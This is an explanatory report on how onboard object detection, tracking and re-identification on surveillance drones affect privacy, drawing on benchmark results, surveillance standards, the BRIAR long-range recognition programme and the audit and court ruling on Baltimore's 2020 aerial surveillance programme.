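# Privacy risks of onboard AI object detection on surveillance drones, and the protections proposed against them

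## What does onboard object detection add to a camera drone?

A surveillance drone is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a camera and sends live video to the ground. Police officers use these drones at emergencies and over crowds, farmers use them to inspect crops and livestock, and ecologists use them to count animals. Until recently, the video was of little use unless somebody watched it. Object detection software takes over part of this work by marking where chosen kinds of objects, such as people or cars, appear in an image. Small, economical chips now let a drone run this software on its own computer before any video goes to the ground. This is called onboard processing.

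A drone with object detection turns video of a street into a running list of where each person is. Software can follow an entry in that list, store it or raise an alert about it without knowing the person's name. The people on the list may never find out. Passers-by have no practical way to tell what a drone overhead can do or whether it is collecting anything, as Arrieta, Scott and Stanley (2021) pointed out in *Privacy Considerations for BVLOS Drones*, a paper for three American civil-liberties groups about flights beyond the pilot's line of sight.

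### One frame, from camera to cloud

The Skydio X10 is a current police drone, which its American manufacturer listed among its products in July 2026 (Skydio, 2026). Roebuck (2026) reported in November that a $1.2 billion deal makes Axon, the company behind Taser weapons and many police body cameras, the only seller of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada. The X10 weighs about 2.1 kilograms and flies for up to 40 minutes. Skydio's published specifications include an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a compact computer for running neural networks, and a Qualcomm chip of a type common in smartphones.

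The product listing *Skydio X10*, aimed at police buyers, advertises a drone with a telephoto camera for spotting people and vehicles as soon as they come into view, and a thermal camera that forms an image from heat. Six more cameras cover every direction for navigation. Each frame goes into the onboard computer's working memory, where later frames soon overwrite it. If the drone is recording, it also saves a copy to storage on the aircraft. According to Dronedesk's specification sheet *Skydio X10*, the drone encrypts its internal disk but not its SD cards, so anyone who finds a lost card could watch the footage.

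The detector works on a copy of the frame, which the software usually shrinks first. Most detectors on drones are neural networks of the YOLO family ("you only look once"), which process the whole image in a single pass. Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, write the output for each object as

*d* = (*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, *s*, *c*)

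where the first four numbers fix two opposite corners of a box around the object, *s* is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and *c* is the class, for example "person". The software then discards every box with a score below a chosen threshold. The woman at the junction might come out as (812, 340, 840, 402, 0.81, person), a line of text with no picture of her in it.

Tracking then links detections of the same object across frames into a path. A typical tracker predicts where each box should have moved since the last frame, pairs the prediction with a new box that overlaps it or looks similar, and gives both the same number. The woman might be track 17 for as long as the pairing succeeds. Because the drone also logs its own position and camera angle, software can convert her boxes into points on a map. This path takes up a few kilobytes, and a copy can remain after the video is deleted.

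The software also uses the boxes to steer the aircraft. When her box is off-centre in the frame, it turns the camera or moves the drone until she is back in the middle. Skydio (2024), which makes the X10, describes it as able to track subjects with minimal input from the pilot, but gives no figure for how often the drone loses its target.

Meanwhile, a compressed copy of the video leaves the drone. Skydio's *X10 Data Sheet* gives a range of 12 kilometres for the direct radio link and no limit where there is mobile phone coverage. Both links use encryption. According to Skydio, the pilot can fly from a web browser and hand control to a colleague elsewhere, so the video may reach several computers, any of which could save it. The copies that last longest are usually in cloud storage, and the rules of the department or company flying the drone largely determine how long they are kept. *A Category-Selective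 Encryption Framework for Privacy Protection of UAV Images* (Yan, Shang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the air-to-ground link and the cloud as the points where images of people can leak.

### Detecting, tracking, re-identifying and naming

Public debate about drones often conflates four tasks: detection, tracking, re-identification and identification. Detection locates a person in the image. Tracking establishes that she is the same person seen moments earlier. If she walks into a station and comes out by another door, her track breaks and the system gives her a new number. Re-identification links the two tracks by matching the same person across different cameras or times, without necessarily knowing her name. Identifying her by name takes something more, such as face recognition (matching a face to a stored image to name or verify a person), a number plate or the address she walks home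 to.

A drone without face recognition can still follow people for hours, and several drones can share the tracking. *A Topology-Aware Spatiotemporal Handover Framework for Continuous Multi-UAV Tracking* (2026) describes a system that passes a tracked object from one drone to the next. The system is designed to run onboard so that the drones don't have to stream all their video to a central server. It was tested on a Jetson Orin NX, a computer from the same family as the X10's.

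Identifying a person from the air is also far harder than detecting one. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ten years of research, cites a face-recognition network that scored 99.13% on ordinary photographs but 4.95% on drone footage of people who were not cooperating. The network dates from 2015, so the size of that gap is out of date. The distance at which a drone can identify someone today depends on the camera as much as on the software.

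### How to read a detector's score

Take a photograph with five people in it. A detector returns four boxes, which the table ranks by confidence.

| Box | Confidence | Contents | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | a person | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 2 | 0.85 | a person | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 3 | 0.60 | a bollard | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 4 | 0.45 | a person | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |

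Recall is the share of the objects present that a detector finds, here three people out of five, or 60%. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, here three out of four, or 75%. Both depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.7 removes the box around the bollard, which increases precision to 100%, but it also removes the fourth box, which was correct, so recall drops to 40%.

Average precision does not depend on any one threshold. It adds up the precision at each correct box, counts zero for each person the detector never found, and divides by the number of people, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 55%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes. It runs from 0 to 100% and measures how well a detector or a matching system ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If the same detector scored 85% on cars, its mAP would be 70%, which overstates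 its 55% performance on people.

A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn one enough. The overlap ratio is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The mAP50 score requires a ratio of at least 0.5, while a stricter version averages the results for ten minimum ratios from 0.5 to 0.95. The same error in position lowers the ratio more for small objects. If a box of 50 by 50 pixels is off by one pixel sideways and one down, the ratio is still 0.92, but for a box of 5 by 5 pixels it falls to 0.47, which counts as a miss.

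### How well detectors find people from the air

The standard test is VisDrone, a set of drone images taken in 14 Chinese cities from heights of 30 to 100 metres. Sarmah and colleagues trained the smallest version of YOLOv8, a popular detector, on these images. It missed about six people in ten (a recall of 41%) and had an mAP50, a measure of detection accuracy, of 44.8%. *DroneScan-YOLO* (Bellec, 2026) started with a larger version of YOLOv8 that missed 62% of pedestrians and reduced that to 37%, mainly by doubling the width and height of the input images and adding a layer for tiny objects.

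Cars are much easier to detect than people. The best model tested on VisDrone's validation images in *LiG-DETR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reached 64.4% on the strict score for cars, 34.9% for people standing or walking and 27.5% for people in other postures, such as sitting. Adding a thermal camera helps, but small figures are still hard to detect. The detector in *MQCODet* (2026), which combines colour and thermal images, scored 79.4% mAP50 for people on a different test set, VTUAV-det. On the strict score, it reached 60.4% for large figures and 24.1% for small ones.

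People usually look small in drone images. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average person in the VisDrone dataset takes up 0.044% of the image, or roughly 30 by 30 pixels in a frame of about two million pixels. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that 22% of all VisDrone objects are smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. The software then loses more detail by shrinking the image for the detector. If it reduces a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 640, a person 18 pixels tall becomes less than 6 pixels tall. Becker, Bayer and colleagues found in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (2026) that detectors pick up almost nothing below about 6 pixels.

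Shrinking the image less can improve detection. Becker and colleagues found that a small network working on 2,048-pixel images scored 1.7 points higher than a larger one working on 1,280-pixel images, with nearly the same amount of computation. Low resolution explains only part of the difficulty, though. When they halved the resolution of large objects, recall fell by just 0.03, but it was a further 0.09 lower for objects that had been that small from the start. They attribute most of the remaining difficulty to crowding and to people partly hidden behind other things. The overhead view also makes detection harder, since a person seen from directly above is little more than a head and shoulders. Light and weather matter as well. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained only on cloudy scenes scored 34.8% on other cloudy scenes, 26.7% in fog and 22.0% at night.

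Such tests are careful and easy to repeat, so the evidence on still images is strong, but it probably understates what a drone achieves in flight. The detector may find a person in one frame whom it missed in the last, although misses tend to repeat because somebody half hidden by a tree stays half hidden for a while. A pilot can also zoom in or descend. Sarmah and colleagues flew a small consumer drone over a university campus at 15 to 30 metres and reported near-total reliability between 16 and 25 metres, though the detector lost some people against grass and others beside a row of banners. They did not count detections or misses, so the flights are weaker evidence than the benchmark.

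### What fits on the aircraft

That consumer drone's processor was too weak to run the detector, so its video went to the remote controller, through a phone to a local network, and then to a workstation with a graphics card. Almost any drone with a live feed can therefore use object detection running on the ground, but images of everyone in view must first leave the aircraft.

Onboard processing needs a light computer that uses little power. Tests in *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) used a Jetson Orin NX limited to 10 watts, on which the smallest network processed 43.7 frames a second and a heavier one 11.5. Running at 10 watts for a 40-minute flight uses less than half the charge of a typical smartphone battery, so a small detector shortens the flight only slightly. Onboard hardware limits accuracy more than flying time. The best model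 from Zhang and colleagues needs about five times as much computation as the network it builds on, and it ran at 18 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, which is far too heavy and uses far too much power for a two-kilogram drone.

Tests in flight and of full processing chains confirm that the modest versions of onboard detection work. In *FlyPose* (2026), a drone with a maximum take-off weight of 35 kilograms carried a more powerful Jetson, which found people and estimated their body posture in 20 milliseconds per frame. However, the camera's video stream delivered each frame about 300 milliseconds after the event, in which time a walking person covers some 40 centimetres. A farming study, *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), ran fruit detection, tracking and counting together on one of the smaller Jetsons at more than 30 frames a second. The same chain would work with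 a detector for people.

### Who does the watching

Without object detection, at least one person has to watch a drone's video feed for as long as it needs monitoring, so a good deal of footage has gone unexamined. A detector running at 30 frames a second draws a box around each person it finds in each frame, whether two people are in view or two hundred. An operator can set an alert for when somebody enters a yard, or have the drone follow one person, and then do something else.

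In 2021 Arrieta and colleagues warned that autonomous flight would let one person oversee several drones at once. Manufacturers now present this as a selling point. In *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Lawrence (2026) reports Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, explaining how more reliable and more autonomous aircraft could let police expand "drone as first responder" programmes, which send a remotely flown drone to emergency calls, without adding an operator for each drone. These programmes appeal to police because of their speed. Axon says that agencies using Skydio's system have cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65%, though this is a seller's figure and an upper bound.

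Somebody still has to spend time on alerts, because detectors raise false alarms and miss people. In the VisDrone test by Sarmah and colleagues, precision was 57.4%, so more than four in ten of the detector's boxes did not correctly locate a person. An operator can raise the detection threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the software will then miss more people.

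## From what height and distance can a drone identify a person?

A detector can mark a figure 20 pixels tall, but most face-recognition software needs dozens of pixels across the face alone. Flying height matters less for identification than pixel density, the number of image pixels that cover one metre of the scene. Pixel density depends on the lens and sensor as well as height, so two drones at the same height can record very different amounts of detail about the same person.

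### How many pixels cover a metre

Imagine a camera pointing straight at a wall *d* metres away. The line from the lens to the middle of the picture splits the view into two right-angled triangles, each with half the field of view, *θ*/2, at the lens. Half the visible width of wall is therefore *d* × tan(*θ*/2), and a picture *N* pixels wide has a pixel density of

*ρ* = *N* / (2 × *d* × tan(*θ*/2))

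Assuming a field of view of 84 degrees, which is typical of a drone's wide camera, a picture taken from 120 metres away covers a width of 216 metres. If the picture is 4,000 pixels wide, it has 4,000 / 216, or about 18.5, pixels per metre. Seen from the side, a person 1.7 metres tall would be 31 pixels tall, with a face about three pixels wide.

An optical zoom magnifies the image before it reaches the sensor. A 20-fold optical zoom narrows the visible width to about 11 metres and increases the density to about 370 pixels per metre, which puts nearly 60 pixels across the same face. That view is too narrow for searching a street, but a drone with two cameras can detect people with a wide-angle camera and then aim the zoom camera at one of them.

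Digital zoom enlarges the middle of the picture. Each original pixel still covers 5.4 centimetres of the scene, and software fills the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. Cropping can preserve detail if the camera would otherwise shrink the whole picture for the live feed, but it can't add detail that the sensor didn't record. Restoration software is designed to undo blur, but it can invent facial features. Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, trained restoration and face recognition together to limit that risk. The share of true matches that their system accepted rose only from 62.9% to 64.1%.

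The distance in the formula is the straight line from camera to person. If the drone hovers at 120 metres and the person stands 120 metres away along the ground, that distance is 170 metres and the wide camera's density falls to 13 pixels per metre. Blur reduces the useful detail further. At 370 pixels per metre, one pixel covers 2.7 millimetres, and a person walking across the view moves that far in about a 500th of a second. A night-time exposure of a 50th of a second would blur the person's face by about ten pixels.

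### What the surveillance standard asks for

The 2014 edition of IEC 62676-4, the international guideline for planning video surveillance, set 250 pixels per metre as the level for identifying someone. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025) replaced that edition in October 2025. In Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025), Michael Meissner, who led the revision, traces the figure to analogue television. He says it is based on the assumption that a person who filled the height of the screen was clearly identifiable, and does not account for poor light, noise or compression. He cites police image experts who consider it impossible to identify someone "beyond reasonable doubt" from video.

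The new edition has no "identify" level. *New Standard for Video Surveillance*, a page by JVSG, a company that sells camera-planning software, lists all seven of its levels. The distances in the table below come from applying the formula to the example camera.

| Level | Pixels per metre | Purpose | Maximum distance, wide lens | Maximum distance, 20-fold zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | noticing that something moves | 111 m | 2.2 km |
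| Outline | 40 | seeing which way it moves | 56 m | 1.1 km |
| Discern | 80 | making out people, vehicles or animals | 28 m | 555 m |
| Perceive | 125 | following people's movements | 18 m | 355 m |
| Characterise | 250 | type of person, gait, behaviour | 9 m | 178 m |
| Validate | 500 | recognising a known person | 4 m | 89 m |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | identifying a person with high certainty | 1.5 m | 30 m |

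At 120 metres, the wide camera doesn't quite reach the lowest level. The zoom camera is between "characterise" and "validate". Reaching "validate", which Meissner calls sufficient for most face-recognition software, would take a 27-fold zoom. These levels are planning targets for ordinary security cameras, so a person may still be recognisable in footage that misses one.

### Why a steep view hides the face

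A camera directly overhead cannot capture an upright face, however strong its zoom. The face's visible height shrinks as the camera points down more steeply, to 87% at 30 degrees below the horizontal and to half at 60 degrees. The brow or a hat may also cover the eyes.

A steep camera angle also makes it harder to recognise people by the way they walk. Nguyen and colleagues cite a gait-recognition system whose first guess was right 88.9% of the time when the camera looked down at 30 to 60 degrees, but only 34.3% of the time at 60 to 80 degrees.

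An operator who wants a shallower viewing angle has to move the drone back or fly lower. At a height of 120 metres, a camera looking down at 30 degrees films people from 240 metres away, which halves the pixel density of the 20-fold zoom to 185 pixels per metre. Flying lower gives a better angle and more detail, but people are more likely to notice the drone.

### Matching people across drone and ground video

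Re-identification can work without a visible face by using clothing, build and movement. In a typical test, the software receives one clip of a person and ranks other clips by how likely they are to show the same person. The results include mAP, which scores the whole ranking, and first-guess accuracy, the share of searches in which the top clip is correct.

*VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) tests how height and distance affect the identification of people from drones. The researchers recorded 371 people on university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India. Each person first walked for 20 seconds in front of ground-level cameras, then was filmed outdoors by drones in two sessions, wearing different clothes in each. Each session used 18 camera positions, at heights of 5.8 to 120 metres and up to 120 metres away along the ground, looking down at 30, 60 or 90 degrees.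 Ten research teams entered systems, which had to match people who did not appear in the training data.

The best system, from Dalian University of Technology, reached 43.93% mAP when it matched drone clips to ground video, and its top match was correct 37.8% of the time. It reached only 20.1% mAP when it matched drone clips to each other. When it searched drone footage for a person seen in a ground clip, its top match was correct 69.7% of the time, but mAP was 35.4%. Each person appears in many drone clips, so a system can find the easiest one and still miss most of the others.

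Height reduced matching accuracy the most. Averaged over all entries, mean average precision (mAP) for drone-to-ground matching fell from 33.22% at low altitude to 17.66% at very high altitude, with a sharp drop above 80 metres. For matching between drone clips, it fell from 23.11% to 6.64%. Viewing angle mattered less, with mAP of 29.11% for the shallowest view and 25.73% for straight down, probably because the systems rely little on faces. For the worst combination of height, angle and distance, Hambarde and colleagues expect 10 to 15% mAP, which they consider close to random in a large collection.

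The change of clothes makes this harder than finding someone another camera filmed ten minutes ago. Results are also much better at moderate heights. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists a system whose first guess was correct 85.3% of the time when matching drone images to ground images, and 89.4% of the time in the other direction, on a set of 388 people filmed on a campus from 15 to 45 metres.

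Those figures are hard to reconcile with the benchmark in *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026). First-guess accuracy on it fell from 36.0% at a height of 10 metres to 15.9% at 15 metres. Lost detail is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the example's wide camera, looking down at 45 degrees as the benchmark's drone did, would still record about 105 pixels per metre from 15 metres up, enough to show clothing well.

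The make-up of the test set is a better explanation. Guo and colleagues matched vehicles and roadside equipment as well as people. Roadside equipment, some of which looks very similar, made up 6% of the samples at 10 metres and 32% at 15 metres. They also used a standard matching network without trying to improve it. Their result agrees with other findings that height makes recognition harder, but it can't show how much five extra metres matter for recognising people.

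Better software can recover some of the lost accuracy. Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Rectifying Geometry-Induced Similarity Distortions for Real-World Aerial-Ground Person Re-Identification*, use the drone's height and camera angle to adjust how their network compares two images. They report more robust matching on four benchmarks, even from views that were not in the training data.

### Combining face, gait and body shape

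The largest effort to recognise people at long range is BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, set up in 2021. It funds software to recognise people from more than 300 metres away, from towers and drones, and through air turbulence that distorts the picture. Research teams filmed consenting volunteers at close range indoors and then outdoors from up to 1,000 metres away, at angles of up to 50 degrees. One of the aircraft was a petrol-powered drone that can fly at 400 metres for eight hours. The dataset has grown, and *AttriBE* (2026) uses recordings of 2,077 people.

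FarSight, a BRIAR system that Michigan State University and three other universities developed, works in four steps:

1. It finds and tracks each person. Two detectors have to agree, because the main one sometimes mistook traffic cones for bodies.
2. It reduces the distortion of the face by combining several frames, and skips this when a quick check suggests that it won't help.
3. Separate networks turn the face, the gait (the way the person walks) and the body shape into lists of numbers, and the software compares each list with those of everyone in a database.
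4. It combines the three sets of similarity scores according to the quality of the images.

In the last step, several small networks, called experts, each combine the scores differently. The final scores are the weighted sum *S*′ = Σ *W*ₓ*S*ₓ, where *S*ₓ is expert *x*'s output and *W*ₓ its weight. If the face is clear, most of the weight goes to an expert that relies on it. If the person turns away, the weight shifts to experts that rely on gait and body shape.

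The numbers stored for one person take up about 41 kilobytes, so records of a million people would fit on a USB stick. But even on server graphics cards, FarSight processes only seven frames of high-definition video a second, so a police force would have to run it on the ground rather than on a two-kilogram drone.

Liu and colleagues tested FarSight on 1,339 videos of 424 volunteers, filmed from long distances or raised viewpoints, including drones. The database also contained 675 other people. In the table, a shortlist is correct if the right person is among the first 20 names. The miss rate comes from a harder task, in which the person may not be in the database. It is the share of people in the database whom the software fails to find when its threshold is set so that it falsely matches one in 100 people who aren't in it.

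| Method | Correct shortlist, face visible | Correct shortlist, face unusable | Miss rate, face visible | Miss rate, face unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 80.0% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait only | 93.2% | 90.6% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape only | 82.9% | 79.1% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All three (2025) | 95.5% | 91.0% | 44.9% | 69.3% |
| All three (first version, 2023) | 77.7% | 62.0% | 79.2% | 91.1% |

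Gait is the best single cue for producing a shortlist, but on its own it misses three in four people in the harder task of reporting a match. A shortlist of 20 can include several people who walk alike, but for a match the software has to tell them apart. Faces distinguish people better when the image is good enough.

In a separate 2025 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, the database held a frontal photograph of each person. At the same rate of false matches, FarSight missed 32%, compared with 53% and 66% for two commercial systems and 54% for the other remaining BRIAR team.

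Progress has been rapid since 2023. *Whole-body Detection, Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (Huang, Kathirvel and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that detected bodies at up to 500 metres with a combined precision and recall score of 98.29%. But when it searched a database of 544 people, its shortlist of 20 included the right person only 75.13% of the time. *TransFIRA+* (2026) reports that current face and body models can still recognise people in many badly degraded BRIAR frames, so a picture that looks useless to a human viewer may still identify someone. However, *GaitFace* (2026), which introduces another long-distance dataset, describes its own tests as difficult for the best available methods.

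It is unclear how well these results apply to small drones. FarSight's main scores combine drone footage with video from distant cameras on the ground, and in the data that Huang and colleagues used, only 75 of nearly 6,000 test recordings came from higher-flying drones. Whether the results apply also depends on the camera. In BRIAR footage, the distance between a person's eyes is 15 to 100 pixels, or roughly 240 to 1,600 pixels per metre for eyes 6.3 centimetres apart. The example's 20-fold zoom would put 23 pixels between the eyes at 120 metres, near the bottom of that range, and fewer than three at 1,000 metres.

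Performance also depends on which cameras captured the training data. *FarSight* (2023), which describes the first version of the system, reports that face recognition improved with distance because the long-range cameras were more like those used in training.

### Number plates

A number plate can lead to a name without face recognition. Plates have large characters in a standard format, and anyone with access to the registration database can look up the registered keeper. That person may not be the driver, but a plate outside a house or a clinic is often enough to work out who is there.

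Under the 2025 standard, somebody can reconstruct a licence plate at 500 pixels per metre and read it clearly at 1,500, if motion blur is acceptable. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Skydio's Autonomy Could Change the Game for Public Safety*, a Skydio engineer states that the company's X10 police drone can read a plate from 800 feet (244 metres) away at a height of 150 feet (46 metres). The angle is plausible, since the drone would be looking down at only 11 degrees and could see an upright plate almost square-on.

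The example's 20-fold zoom would record about 180 pixels per metre at that distance, far below the level the standard sets for plates. Characters seven centimetres tall would still be about 13 pixels high, which a person might read in a sharp frame. The claim is therefore credible for a parked car in good light with a strong lens, but it comes from the manufacturer and the article gives no success rate.

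### Which claims hold up

The geometry is certain, and there is good evidence that recognition gets worse with height. The evidence on how well drones recognize people in actual use is weaker, because the experiments used volunteers and mostly counted matches within small databases.

A drone at 120 metres cannot recognise faces with an ordinary wide lens. With a strong optical zoom, a shallow angle and good light, it could plausibly capture a face that software can compare with a few candidates. At heights of 15 to 45 metres, re-identification works well enough to help an operator find somebody again, but the results don't support relying on it from 100 metres up.

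A drone cannot reliably pick wanted people out of a crowd from far away. If software with FarSight's error rates for visible faces scanned 10,000 people, ten of whom were in its database, it would find five or six of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in 20 would be right. With the lower miss rate from the NIST evaluation, it would find about seven and raise just as many false alarms. An officer who treated each alert as an identification would stop many innocent people.

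A person filmed from high up can still be identified. The operator can zoom in, a camera on the ground may have filmed the same person up close, and the person's route may lead to their home. A police department that says its drones fly too high to identify anyone would also need to state which lenses the drones carry and how close they come to people.

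## What does continuous tracking reveal when no face is visible?

Footage too coarse to show a person's face can still reveal where they live, where they work and whom they visit. This requires persistent monitoring, which means filming the same area continuously or repeatedly to follow people's movements over time. The best-documented example is a police programme that photographed much of Baltimore in 2020. It used crewed aircraft, not drones, and wide-area motion imagery, which photographs a whole city district about once a second.

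Persistent Surveillance Systems, the company that flew the aircraft, limited the resolution of its pictures and called this a privacy protection. Each pixel covered about 37 centimetres of ground, which gives 2.7 pixels per metre, roughly a seventh of what the 2025 surveillance standard sets for detecting movement. An audit by the Policing Project (2020), a centre at New York University's law school, reports that most people appeared as one to a few dim pixels. Analysts couldn't make out anyone's race and could mistake a motionless person for a bush.

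### From a dot to a name

Continuous tracking can reveal where a person lives and works, which may be enough to identify them. For example, an analyst might see a dot leave a terraced house at 7.40 on a weekday morning and follow it from one picture to the next, second by second, until it stops at a hospital. The analyst can then find the address at each end on a street map. If the dot makes the same trip on other mornings, it probably belongs to somebody who lives in that house and works at that hospital. Few households include two such people, so anyone who can look up the residents has a name or a very short list.

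The Baltimore analysts often got the name from cameras on the ground instead, which may show a face or number plate. Their software showed the exact second a path crossed a street camera's view, which saved hours of searching video. One person they tracked passed more than 70 of the city's cameras. In one investigation, analysts followed a suspect past a shop's private camera. Detectives watched the footage from that moment, identified the suspect with face-recognition software and made an arrest.

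Detectives could also start with a known car. Automatic plate readers showed them where and when it had passed, and analysts followed it forwards and backwards in time from there. In one case the company had pictures for 17, 18 and 22 July but none for the days in between. With the help of plate readers and street cameras, the analysts found the car on all three days, listed 11 places where it stopped and noted that a woman was driving it on the last day.

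Analysts also sorted the people and vehicles they followed into categories, including suspects, possible witnesses and "associates", who had interacted with a suspect. Someone could therefore end up in an investigation file because they had met a suspect.

### How few points single someone out

Phone records provide the main evidence that people's movements are distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, analysed 15 months of records from about 1.5 million people. The records gave hourly locations, accurate to about 150 metres in cities and up to 15 kilometres in the countryside, according to *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the federal Fourth Circuit's appeal ruling on the Baltimore programme. Four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

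A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. Suppose that one person in 50 is near a given phone mast at a given hour, and that people move independently of each other. The expected number of other people who match all four points is

1,500,000 × (1/50)⁴ = 0.24

so most people would have no double. Real movements overlap more than this, because neighbours and colleagues make similar journeys, which helps explain why some people did not stand out.

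Singling someone out in this way means that only one trace in the data fits the four points. It doesn't supply a name, but a person who already knows where somebody was on four occasions, such as a colleague or a detective with plate-reader records, can pick out that trace and read the rest of it. The judges cite later supporting work by Dániel Kondor and colleagues (2018), who concluded that following somebody for only a short time can be enough to re-identify them in such data.

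Phone records link all the points from one phone, but an aerial track breaks when the person enters a building or the aircraft returns to base. The Baltimore tracks often lasted a few hours or less. Someone has to join these fragments before the phone research fully applies. Joining them is easy for a car that stays outside a house overnight and hard for a pedestrian who enters a busy office block. But investigators don't have to rely on random points, and a home and a workplace reveal far more than two arbitrary places on the way.

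### What Baltimore promised and what it did

Baltimore's police first hired the company in secret. The aircraft had flown about 300 hours in 2016 when journalists revealed the programme, and a public outcry ended it. The police tried again openly in 2020, with public meetings and a contract that the city's spending board approved on 1 April. Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropic organisation, paid for the flights, which ran from 1 May to 31 October.

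Each picture covered about 32 square miles (83 square kilometres). The aircraft flew only by day, for at least 40 hours a week, and up to 25 analysts worked on the pictures in two shifts. The contract limited investigations to murders and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings. The police kept to that list, but the auditors found that the programme departed from its public description in other ways.

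| | What the city planned or said | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Area | About 90% of the city, on four flight paths | 99% of flights in the first five months were over East and West Baltimore |
| Targets | People and vehicles at crime scenes, and those who met them | Also visitors to a suspect's mother's home, and cars that analysts had not followed from a crime scene |
| Duration | Twelve hours at most | Several days in some cases |
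| Storage | 45 days, unless the pictures were evidence | Most pictures kept indefinitely |

The police called investigations that did not start from a crime scene "supplemental requests", a term that does not appear in the contract. A crime scene limits whom the police can follow, and an auditor can check afterwards that the crime took place. In a supplemental request, officers choose whom to follow without that starting point. The company told its analysts to limit multi-day tracking to four days, but detectives could make several such requests in one investigation.

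The 45-day limit on keeping images failed because, when the police asked for help with a crime and the aircraft had filmed something relevant, the company kept that whole day's images of the entire area. Its software couldn't reliably save part of a picture, and its managers thought a full day's images might help the prosecution or the defence. The police made so many requests that the company kept the images from most days, and the police could reuse images saved for one case in another. The city's limit for street-camera footage was 28 days.

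When the flights ended, the company held 6.7 million pictures covering 1,917 hours. In January 2021, the company and the police deleted most of them, keeping the 14.2% they considered the minimum needed for about 200 cases.

The evidence on how the programme operated is strong. The auditors interviewed police and company staff and read case reports, and both organisations checked a draft for errors. But pandemic restrictions prevented the auditors from visiting, and Wasileski, Ficenec and Nader (2021), who surveyed residents for the University of Baltimore, state that Arnold Ventures also funded the audit. The audit's critical findings suggest that this funding did not bias it in the programme's favour.

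### Did it help solve crimes?

Most serious crimes happened outside the aircraft's flight hours or coverage. The Daily Herald reported that Baltimore had 778 crimes of the listed types between May and July 2020, of which 181 happened during flight hours and 96 of those in areas the cameras covered. The share was similar for murders. CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program* reports that 17 of 121 murders between 1 May and 20 August happened during flight hours in covered areas.

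Police had provisionally closed 17 of the 81 cases with aerial analysis by arrest (21%), compared with 113 of the other 697 (16%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. In January 2021, RAND (2021), which evaluated the effect on crime, reported a statistically significant difference in clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve.

Even a reliable difference between cases wouldn't show that the aircraft caused it, because the crimes with aerial pictures happened in daylight, when witnesses and ordinary cameras also see more. RAND's researchers also pointed out that flights might push crime into the night or take police time away from other cases, so measuring the effect on the city would mean looking at all crimes. The evidence that the programme helped is therefore weak, but that doesn't show the programme failed.

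### Why the judges split eight to seven

Baltimore activists sued shortly before the flights began. A district judge refused to stop the programme, and a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision two to one in November 2020. The full court reversed it eight to seven in June 2021.

The majority relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court decided that police need a warrant for a person's phone location history. The Court reasoned that people expect others to see them on a particular journey, but do not expect the police to have a record of all their journeys. Chief Judge Gregory gave three reasons for applying this to Baltimore. First, police could use the pictures to retrace the movements of somebody they had not suspected when the aircraft flew overhead. Second, the database covered everyone outdoors, and the government itself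 had created it, whereas in *Carpenter* phone companies had collected the data for their own purposes. Third, analysts could combine the tracks with other police records to work out who people were and how they lived. The majority concluded that accessing the database was a search and was unconstitutional without a warrant.

Low resolution did not change this conclusion, because the phone records in *Carpenter* located the suspect only to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, far less precisely than a dot on a photograph. Gaps at night did not change it either, since most people move around mainly by day and sleep at home.

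Judge Wilkinson, writing for the dissenters, argued that the case was over because the city had cancelled the programme and deleted most of the data. He also objected that the majority had decided on a record of under 100 pages, using a study of phones instead of evidence from the programme. He accepted the district judge's finding that analysts could follow people for twelve hours at most and could not tell whether the person leaving a building was the one who had entered it. He compared the flights to roadside checks for drunk drivers, which the Supreme Court allows without suspicion of any particular driver. He also stressed the need for the programme in Baltimore, which had 335 murders in 2020, and feared that cities would turn to more intrusive systems, such as Chicago's 35,000 cameras.

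The dissent reasonably argued for waiting for better evidence, but that evidence would probably have favoured the plaintiffs, because the audit had already documented tracking over several days. The audit wasn't part of the court record, and the majority said they did not rely on it.

The ruling concerns a database of a whole city's movements. The majority distinguished this from earlier cases in which police had watched a particular target from the air, so the ruling doesn't settle whether police may send one drone to one incident. According to *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, a case page by the ACLU, which represented the activists, a settlement in February 2022 bars Baltimore from starting a similar programme and requires the police to destroy its records, subject to the rights of criminal defendants.

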